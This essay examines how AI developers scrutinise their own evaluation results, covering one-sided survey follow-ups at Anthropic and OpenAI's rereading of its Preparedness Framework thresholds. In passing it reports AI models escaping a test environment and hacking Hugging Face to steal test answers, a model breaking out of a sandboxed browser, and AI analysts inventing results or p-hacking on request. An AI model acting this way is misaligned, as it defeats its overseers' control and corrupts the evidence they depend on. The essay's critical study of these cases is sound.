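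Some findings hold when the judge model changes. Desai and colleagues examined whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models in a similar order. Among their nine main results, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of not refusing harmless ones, and a popular test of social bias ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. The team then replaced Qwen3 30B with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge of the stored answers from four tests and recalculated everything. All nine results held, and none of the underlying statistics changed by more than 0.06.

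This is good evidence, but the check was not very demanding. At least four of the nine results involve none of the regraded tests, so they could not have changed. The others depend on how 53 models rank, and a judge that is equally strict with all of them does not change the order. Splitting the models into older and newer halves was a more demanding check. Eight of the nine results held in both halves, and the ninth went in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear.

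The long-term trend in METR's time horizons also held up when METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks and its testing software in January, which required new runs. The estimated time for horizons to double stayed at 196 days. Individual models' horizons can be wrong by a large factor without changing the trend much, as long as the errors don't grow or shrink steadily over time.

Rankings and trends are robust partly because they compare many models, so an error that affects all of them tends to cancel out. A threshold decision usually compares one model's score with a fixed line. If a lenient judge adds five points to every model's score, Heron keeps its rank, but its score rises from 57% to 62%.

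## Unequal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome results

Unequal scrutiny means checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. It can lead an analyst to the answer she wants even if she never tries an alternative judge, weighting or curve. The faults she finds may all be real and her corrections all right, but the mistakes that favour her conclusion stay in the data because nobody looked for them.

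Honest people easily fall into unequal scrutiny because each step is good practice. Heron's analyst acted reasonably in checking the answer keys, but she probably wouldn't have checked them if the score had been under the threshold.

### Why people check bad news twice

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students were told that the before-and-after study found a deterrent effect and the other didn't, and for the rest the results were swapped.

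Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. They found real weaknesses in the other study, but the same weaknesses bothered them much less when they liked the result. Both sides also said the evidence had strengthened their original opinion. Later experiments have often failed to reproduce that last finding, but they have reproduced the uneven judgment of evidence more consistently.

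*Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) describes an experiment in which students tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. Ditto and Lopez argue that people respond to both welcome and unwelcome evidence, but need more of it before they accept an unpleasant conclusion.

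Checking unwelcome results more closely can be rational, because surprising results are more often mistakes. A healthy student, for example, has good reason to doubt a positive test for an illness. A developer that sincerely thinks its model is harmless will find a high score on a dangerous-capability test both unwelcome and surprising, and outsiders can't easily tell which reaction prompted the recheck. The motive makes little difference to readers of the system card, since the remaining errors will tend to understate the model's dangerous capabilities either way.

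Wanting to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment and told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The instruction made little difference to their bias. Other students were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this largely removed the bias. Analysts can apply this reversal test to their own judgments before they settle on a conclusion.

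### Do analysts find what they believe?

In two studies that gave many teams the same data, the analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly associated with their results. One would expect a stronger association if motives distort judgment this much. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football players with darker skin got more red cards from referees. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams a question about immigration and public support for social policies.

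In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau (2024) reanalysed the stored results of the immigration study and found a stronger connection between teams' views and their results. Teams who favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support for social programmes, and teams who opposed it tended to report the reverse. The most opinionated teams also used methods that the other participants rated lower. The reanalysis deserves some caution because it was chosen after the original study had reported little connection. But it suggests that strong views can affect results when they lead people to choose worse methods.

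Unlike a company reviewing its own model, the teams in both projects had no product to release and knew that dozens of others were analysing the same data. A weak association under those conditions is only mildly reassuring.

Researchers can change which result an AI analyst favours and keep everything else the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models analyse three datasets: the referee data, a trial of AI-assisted programming and a long-running survey of American voters. In each run, the AI analyst was given a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and gave a verdict on the hypothesis, all without human help.

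The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, a sceptical one called the hypothesis implausible, and a third called it plausible. A fourth asked the analyst to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was higher with the p-hacking version than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial.

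Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Most of the shift came from telling the analyst to search. This fits the weak association among human analysts, and it suggests that analysts' beliefs affect their results less than searching for a particular result does.

A separate AI auditor read the transcripts of all 4,946 runs and rejected about a third, for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two versions that encouraged searching, compared with 21–23% under the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the versions but didn't close it. The auditor applied the same criteria to every run, so its scrutiny was roughly equal, but it could still accept slanted analyses that were individually defensible. An auditor reading a single transcript also can't tell whether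 someone ran twenty analyses and kept one.

In the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues examined whether AI coding agents bend an analysis to please the user. The agents resisted fairly well when the pressure was obvious, and mostly refused to hunt for a significant result. They were much more willing when the researchers described the same hunt as reporting the upper end of the plausible estimates. Bertran and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models can tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want.

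Such refusals offer little protection against unequal scrutiny, because requests for it sound harmless. If Heron's analyst asked an AI agent to check the answer keys only for questions that Heron got right, the agent could do so honestly and without error, but its corrections could only lower Heron's score.

### How accurate corrections can give a wrong total

Suppose Heron's company asks 16 members of staff whether the model meets a threshold, and five of them think it does. The form is confusing, so everyone has a 0.2 probability of ticking the wrong box. On average, four of the five who think it does will tick yes, and so will 2.2 of the eleven who think it doesn't, giving an expected total of 6.2 yes answers.

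The company can now talk to some of these people again. Assume that every conversation reveals what the person really thinks.

| Whom the company asks again | Expected conversations | Mistakes fixed, out of 3.2 | Final yes count (truth: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Those who ticked yes | 6.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Those who ticked no | 9.8 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Everyone | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

About 35% of the yes answers are mistakes, compared with 10% of the no answers. By going back only to the people who ticked yes, the company fixes more than two-thirds of all the mistakes with fewer than half of the conversations a full recheck would take. But the total hardly gets more accurate, going from 1.2 too high to 1 too low. The recheck could only lower the count or leave it unchanged, because it removed mistaken yes answers but left the mistaken no answers that had partly cancelled them out.

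Doctors routinely use one-sided rechecks. They may order a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram but not after a clear one. This works well if the first test misses few cancers and the second is much more accurate. A staff survey with a confusing question has neither advantage, unless the company knows that people rarely tick "no" by mistake.

Companies sometimes apply one-sided checks to results they would like to keep. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a better cheating detector on the model's answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and the resulting changes made the model look very slightly worse. For the single-agent version, Anthropic checked only the best-scoring setup, found three more suspect answers and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it found 11 suspect answers and reran those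 questions with the leaked answers blocked. The model still got eight right, so marking the three single-agent answers wrong without a rerun was probably a little harsh.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which was then one of its thresholds. Most of the automated tests had become too easy to rule this out. On one set of research tasks, for instance, the model scored 0.612, just over the rule-out line of 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

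The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles because heavy users of the model might have had work that was unusually easy to automate. It expected many yes answers if a model had reached the threshold, but it hadn't decided beforehand how many would be enough to conclude that it had.

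Eleven people said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said that it had sped up their own work very little. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary of the evidence gave the result as 0 out of 16.

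Asking people about contradictory answers is sensible, but Anthropic contacted all five when only several had contradicted themselves, and it described no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom may also have been inconsistent. Estimates of the model's productivity boost went as high as 700%, and several respondents thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. If any of those people had answered "unlikely", their answers also deserved a second look, which would have taken at most eleven more messages.

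The system card gives the original split, so a careful reader could work out what had happened. Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) referred readers to the card, but its table of evidence included only the final result, that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The report also used the survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

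The original survey mattered less in practice than it might seem. Under the policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic said the model was in a "gray zone" and chose to publish a report on that risk anyway. The follow-up was clearly unequal scrutiny, but it's less clear that the conclusion was already settled, because Anthropic contacted the five before the card came out, when the decision may still have been open. Anthropic had released the model by the time the Risk Report repeated the result.

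### What METR found

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report, using some non-public material from Anthropic, and published its findings in May. The original version of the review covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

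One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought it fell short, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that this made the published sentence inaccurate. It suggested saying that one participant hadn't directly answered the question, and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

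The survey's overall result would change little if it were reported as 0 out of 15 with one answer missing, instead of 0 out of 16. But Anthropic had changed an unclear yes to a no, and it had no way to find unclear "no" answers that should have been counted the other way.

METR also thought following up with these five people could bias the survey, since staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed this as a minor issue. Anthropic's account gave METR no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR saw only summaries of them.

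The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how accurate those conversations are. With the invented survey's error rate of 0.2 and perfectly accurate conversations, the final count is certain to be zero if nobody thinks the model meets the threshold. If two people think it does, the count is zero only if both ticked the wrong box, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.04 = 25, which strongly favours nobody holding this view over two people holding it.

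If half of the people who really hold the view give it up when the company contacts them, the probability of losing each of them is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability of losing both is then 0.36, and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.8. If METR's impression was right, the true ratio was probably nearer 25, at least for the people who had misread the question. The people who became more pessimistic on reflection are harder to judge, because some of the eleven might have become more optimistic if anyone had asked them to reflect too.

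METR was more worried about the form. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%, so even a perfect recheck of all 16 couldn't have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

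The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached it. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor problem, but any effect on the answers would have been in the same direction as that of the follow-up.

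METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, however well Anthropic worded the question. In METR's 2025 trial of AI-assisted programming, people overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to question the yes answers, because if staff tend to overrate AI tools, most of the mistakes in its survey may have been among those answers. But the trial was about time saved on programming tasks, so it doesn't establish how people err when they predict what a new model could do with three months of better scaffolding. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

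Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and got median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. It then looked more closely at the seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more, but did not give the lowest estimates the same scrutiny. It could see public work from two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

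However, METR warned that this was an informal review with a lot of room for bias. It excluded survey responses using a points system that covered everyone and penalised contradictions, such as estimates of value and speed that pointed in opposite directions. This removed 10 of the original 359. Anthropic could have used a similar system to choose whom to contact about Opus 4.6.

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and judged the risk to be very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. But by then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

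The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* similarly concluded, around the time of the release, that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that the company's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. These claims can both be true, because a weak procedure will often give the right answer while models are far from a threshold and is more likely to fail when they get close.

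### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic didn't follow up with any respondents to its next survey. In April, it asked 18 people about the strengths and limitations of Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic published these numbers unchanged, adding that it suspected "a clarifying dialogue" would lower them, as it had for Opus 4.6.

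Leaving the raw answers unchanged was an improvement, but the added remark is very weak evidence. If Anthropic talked only to the people who had given high estimates, as it did in February, the estimates could fall or stay the same but couldn't rise, so a prediction that they would fall is unlikely to be wrong. If it talked to all 18 people, nobody knows whether the estimates would rise or fall.

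The change of method also makes the two surveys hard to compare. In the published results, the number of staff who thought a replacement was possible within three months rose from none of 16 to five of 18, which would be an alarming jump in two months. In the original answers, the numbers were five of 16 (31%) and five of 18 (28%). With samples this small and possible differences in wording and participants, the surveys can't show whether staff opinion changed.

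Anthropic described the survey of 18 people as consistent with its view that Mythos Preview wasn't a drop-in replacement. The survey was consistent with that view, but almost any result would have been, because Anthropic expected any high estimates to shrink under questioning.

### A trend line that bent upwards

The same system card introduced a new measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. By April the threshold was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using a statistical method that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. It then plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

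A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and 2 would mean progress had doubled in speed. The ratio depended on where the first line ended and the second began. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. It published the whole range and said that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could also have changed the result. Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

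Anthropic had explained that this was a rule-out measure. If capabilities weren't accelerating, it could be reasonably sure that AI wasn't accelerating them, and if they were, it would have to find out why. A reassuring result would therefore have ended the inquiry, while a worrying one started a search for other explanations. As with mammograms, this relies on the first test missing very little. But the test could miss AI's contribution if, for example, help from AI made up for a slowdown in human research and kept the trend steady.

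Having found an acceleration, Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct reason was that it had traced the identifiable gains to advances by human researchers. In interviews, the people involved confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the reason it could support least in public, because the details were commercially and scientifically sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information. If the account is accurate, it largely answers the question, though other readers have to take it on trust.

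Another reason was that the trend measures only past work. The work that produced Mythos Preview happened before the model existed, so any speedup from AI would have come from earlier models. This is a reasonable point about which model was responsible, but it applies equally to a reassuring result. A steady trend up to April would not have shown how much Mythos Preview could speed up work on the next model either, yet Anthropic had presented a steady trend as grounds for ruling out acceleration. If an earlier model had already been speeding up research considerably, a more capable one would presumably do so too.

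Anthropic also argued that making staff more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. In what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people, its technical staff reported being, on average, about four times as productive with AI as without it. But testing new ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress depends on productivity through a simple power law, a fourfold gain would then speed progress up by about 30%.

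That estimate could be wrong by a lot and still leave the pace short of double. METR's work on surveys also supports Anthropic here, because people tend to report how much faster they finish tasks, which probably overstates the gain in the value of their work. But Anthropic didn't show the calculation behind its estimate. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that some common measures of acceleration are close to useless because having AI changes what work a company does. Others there agreed that Anthropic had a lot to clarify.

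The last reason was that Anthropic had checked early reports of impressive work by the model and found them overstated. During the first weeks of internal use, some staff said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it.

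This check has the same flaw as rechecking only the "yes" answers in a survey. Because it covers only large claims, it will find the exaggerated ones but miss any project in which people underestimated the model's contribution. Anthropic was open about this, writing that "our focus on positive claims provides some selection bias", but it didn't run a different check. It could have picked a random sample of recent projects, including ones where nobody had mentioned the model, and worked out how much the model had contributed to each.

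Anthropic also searched selectively for examples of the model's weaknesses, by scanning internal reports of problems with Claude. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a technical tutorial, some of them after asking for the facts to be checked. Examples like this can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, and Anthropic offered them as illustrations rather than as a measurement. But a company that investigates its model's reported successes and collects its reported failures will make the model look less impressive than it is.

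An outside tester's results are useful because they don't depend on which stories Anthropic's staff chose to report. The tester gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They also saw the model judge ideas poorly and draw overconfident conclusions. The model had very limited time, so it might have done better with more, but the task was also unusually easy to check, which suits AI.

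Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its own experience with the model, which it described as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The conclusion seems plausible, and most of the four reasons have some merit. But Anthropic looked for all of them after seeing the trend bend upwards. If the trend had stayed straight, it is hard to imagine the company interviewing its researchers to find out whether AI had contributed.

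### What changed later in 2026

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the February Risk Report after its review. The report would say that a respondent had never directly answered the question about Opus 4.6, and it would describe the scaffolding improvements in the question as "modest". The survey had used that word, and leaving it out of the report made the result sound slightly stronger. Because METR expected these corrections, it dropped both criticisms from its updated review. It kept its objections to the 50% option and to the argument as a whole because no change of wording could fix those.

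The larger change was in what Anthropic relied on. For Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey, and METR could examine the questions, count the answers and find the one that was missing. For Mythos Preview it relied mainly on one executive's judgment, which Anthropic said was hard to make legible to others. That judgment may be a better guide to what a model can do than a survey with 16 responses. But it gives a reviewer much less to check, which makes it harder to tell whether the executive questioned welcome results as readily as unwelcome ones.

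Anthropic published another Risk Report in August, covering events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, could have requested an external review but hadn't. Thezvi thought it should request one next time. A reviewer with access to staff could put the same follow-up questions to the people who had given reassuring answers.

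## Reinterpreting the threshold instead of the result

Heron's company could have answered the journalist by reinterpreting its 60% line, without dropping any questions or changing any marks. Heron got 62% overall but only 50% on the equipment questions, so the company could have announced that the line applied to each subject separately, because a novice would need help with all three. Heron's March result would then have counted as below the line.

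Outsiders can check this kind of change more easily than a regrading, because safety frameworks are public and transcripts usually aren't. But it takes the company almost no effort, and it weakens the evidence in the same way. A company that can choose between two readings of a rule after seeing the score is like an analyst who can choose between two ways to analyse the data.

### Clarifying, amending and rereading

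Suppose Heron's test plan set the threshold at "60% across the three subjects". This could mean an average or a minimum for each subject, and the company would be clarifying an ambiguous rule by choosing one. A clarification is genuine if careful readers who didn't know the score could have understood the wording either way. The best evidence of this is what people wrote about the rule before anything depended on it.

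Even a genuine clarification can be convenient for the company. Any model that scores at least 60% in every subject also averages at least 60%, so any model that crosses the threshold under the company's reading would also cross it on the average. A model could cross it on the average, however, and still fall short under the company's reading.

Now suppose the plan said "60% of the 200 questions", which isn't ambiguous. The company might still decide that a separate threshold for each subject is better, and amend the plan openly by publishing the new wording with a date and a reason. For the amendment to be open, readers must still be able to see from the record that Heron was over the threshold in force at its release, whatever the new one is.

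If the company instead kept the words "60% of the 200 questions" and said it had always meant 60% in each subject, the text wouldn't support that reading. A reader can check by putting the claimed meaning into the document and seeing whether the rest still makes sense. Here it wouldn't, because a threshold for each subject would not be stated as a share of all 200 questions.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

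OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had released the model without misalignment safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The allegation could be right only if the model counted as High in cybersecurity, the High level required these safeguards, and OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale without adequate safeguards. The public dispute was almost entirely about what the High level required.

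OpenAI accepted the High classification. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass the set levels on all three cyber evaluations. It completed 80% of the scenarios in one of them, a series of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The classification was cautious because OpenAI considered strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

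The requirements for the High level depend on a table in the framework, where OpenAI lists the risks of each capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cyber capability include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could use the model to work on a larger scale, and a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI wrote that the second danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

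OpenAI holds that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. It raised the issue before the Midas Project did, in a system card note where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High model needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

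A review written ten months before the dispute is good evidence that the framework really was unclear. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, and that long-range autonomy might be the crucial capability for triggering them. He is a harsh critic of OpenAI, so he had no reason to invent an ambiguity that would help it.

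OpenAI's reading also partly survives being inserted into the text. The safeguards entry still makes sense with the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" added, and it then matches the risk beside it. But the condition fits less well with two other parts of the framework:

- OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was something to argue in a safeguards report, and not a reason to skip the report.
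- In a separate table, OpenAI gives a possible response to long-range autonomy, which is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any autonomous model that is High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat this.

Neither point is decisive, since policy documents are often repetitive. But the simplest reading of the safeguards column is that High cyber capability was enough. When OpenAI clarified the unclear document, it chose the less natural reading, which was also the one that let it release the model without further work.

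Even on that reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson later said that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

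The outside tests in the card gave mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It added cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If failing to rule out a capability had been enough in both cases, the weakness of the autonomy tests would have been a reason to add the misalignment safeguards.

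OpenAI's own account also makes it hard to argue that the safeguards were in place anyway. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low risk of misalignment. But the monitoring checked activity only after it had happened, and OpenAI wrote that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

### What California's law adds

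A developer that breaks its own framework may now also be breaking the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the content of a framework largely to the developer. But a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and must not make misleading statements about whether it has done so. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

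The law covers catastrophic risks, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. One listed way this could happen is a model evading its developer's control, so safeguards against misalignment are relevant. Developers that don't comply with their own frameworks face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's Attorney General enforces the law.

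Under SB 53, it therefore matters a great deal whether a company has amended its rule or only reinterpreted it. If OpenAI had published a revised framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could have objected to little except the revision itself. OpenAI instead left the old text in force and explained what it had meant, so its compliance depends on which reading is right. It is unclear how much weight a court would give to an intention that the company disclosed on the day it benefited from it.

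Nolan (2026) reported both sides in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There appears to have been no public ruling on the allegation since, so no authority has settled what the framework means.

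### Did a model reach "Critical" in July 2026?

A second dispute concerned the top level of the same framework. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, asked whether either model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If one had, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

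A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. One is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Zero-day exploits use flaws unknown to the software's makers. The other way is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading of the criteria pointed to Critical, since the models had worked for days without guidance and combined several zero-day exploits. But he noted that the flaws might not have covered all severity levels. For example, a model might also need to show it could take deep control of an operating system.

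Johnston's doubt affects only the exploit route. A single incident could hardly show that a model can break into many critical systems at every level of severity, so the critics' case is stronger on the strategy route, where severity doesn't matter. Whether the attack qualifies under that route depends on how new it was and how well defended Hugging Face was, and the definition doesn't set a minimum for either. It's also hard to say which model deserves the label, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* attributed the attack to a combination of models.

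OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the classification, but said it would publish a technical report after a review. On 7 August, OpenAI stated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September it called Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that the unreleased July model had not received the designation, but OpenAI didn't explain in either announcement how it had applied the definition to that model, so outsiders can't tell whether the definition's text supports OpenAI's reading. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

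The Astra decision gives some idea of what OpenAI considers sufficient. In tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and in a well-defended operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI also reported that Astra found and used two zero-day flaws during a benchmark. These results are close to the deep access that Johnston thought the definition might require, so OpenAI may have been reading "all severity levels" strictly all along, although it didn't publish evidence for that reading until five weeks after people asked for it.

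OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI then judged Astra by the old definition, although this delayed the model and required the company to strengthen its safeguards. However, whoever writes the new definition will know how Astra performed.

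### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic changes its Responsible Scaling Policy more often and more visibly than OpenAI changes its framework. Anthropic lists every version with its date on one page and summarises the changes. For some versions it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked.

| Version | In force from | Main change | Redline on the page | Nearby model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
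| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | No | None within weeks |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Yes | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, same month |
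| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, same month |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised chemical and biological weapons threshold | Yes | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, weeks later |

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced some of its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring. Anthropic listed both among the instances where it had fallen short of the full letter of its requirements, then changed the rules. The new version clarified how to count the interval between evaluations and also doubled it to six months, which made the rule easier to meet. But Anthropic left on the record that it had fallen short under the old rules, which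 OpenAI didn't do in February 2026.

Version 2.2 is harder to defend. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so an insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state now fell outside the standard, where previously the insider had to be both.

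Anthropic called this a minor revision. It published a redline before the release, so it changed the rule openly rather than quietly reinterpreting it. But in its summary, Anthropic didn't explain the change or say whether its security would have met the old wording. If it would have, the amendment made no difference to Opus 4, but otherwise Anthropic avoided failing its own rule by changing it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected at the time that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

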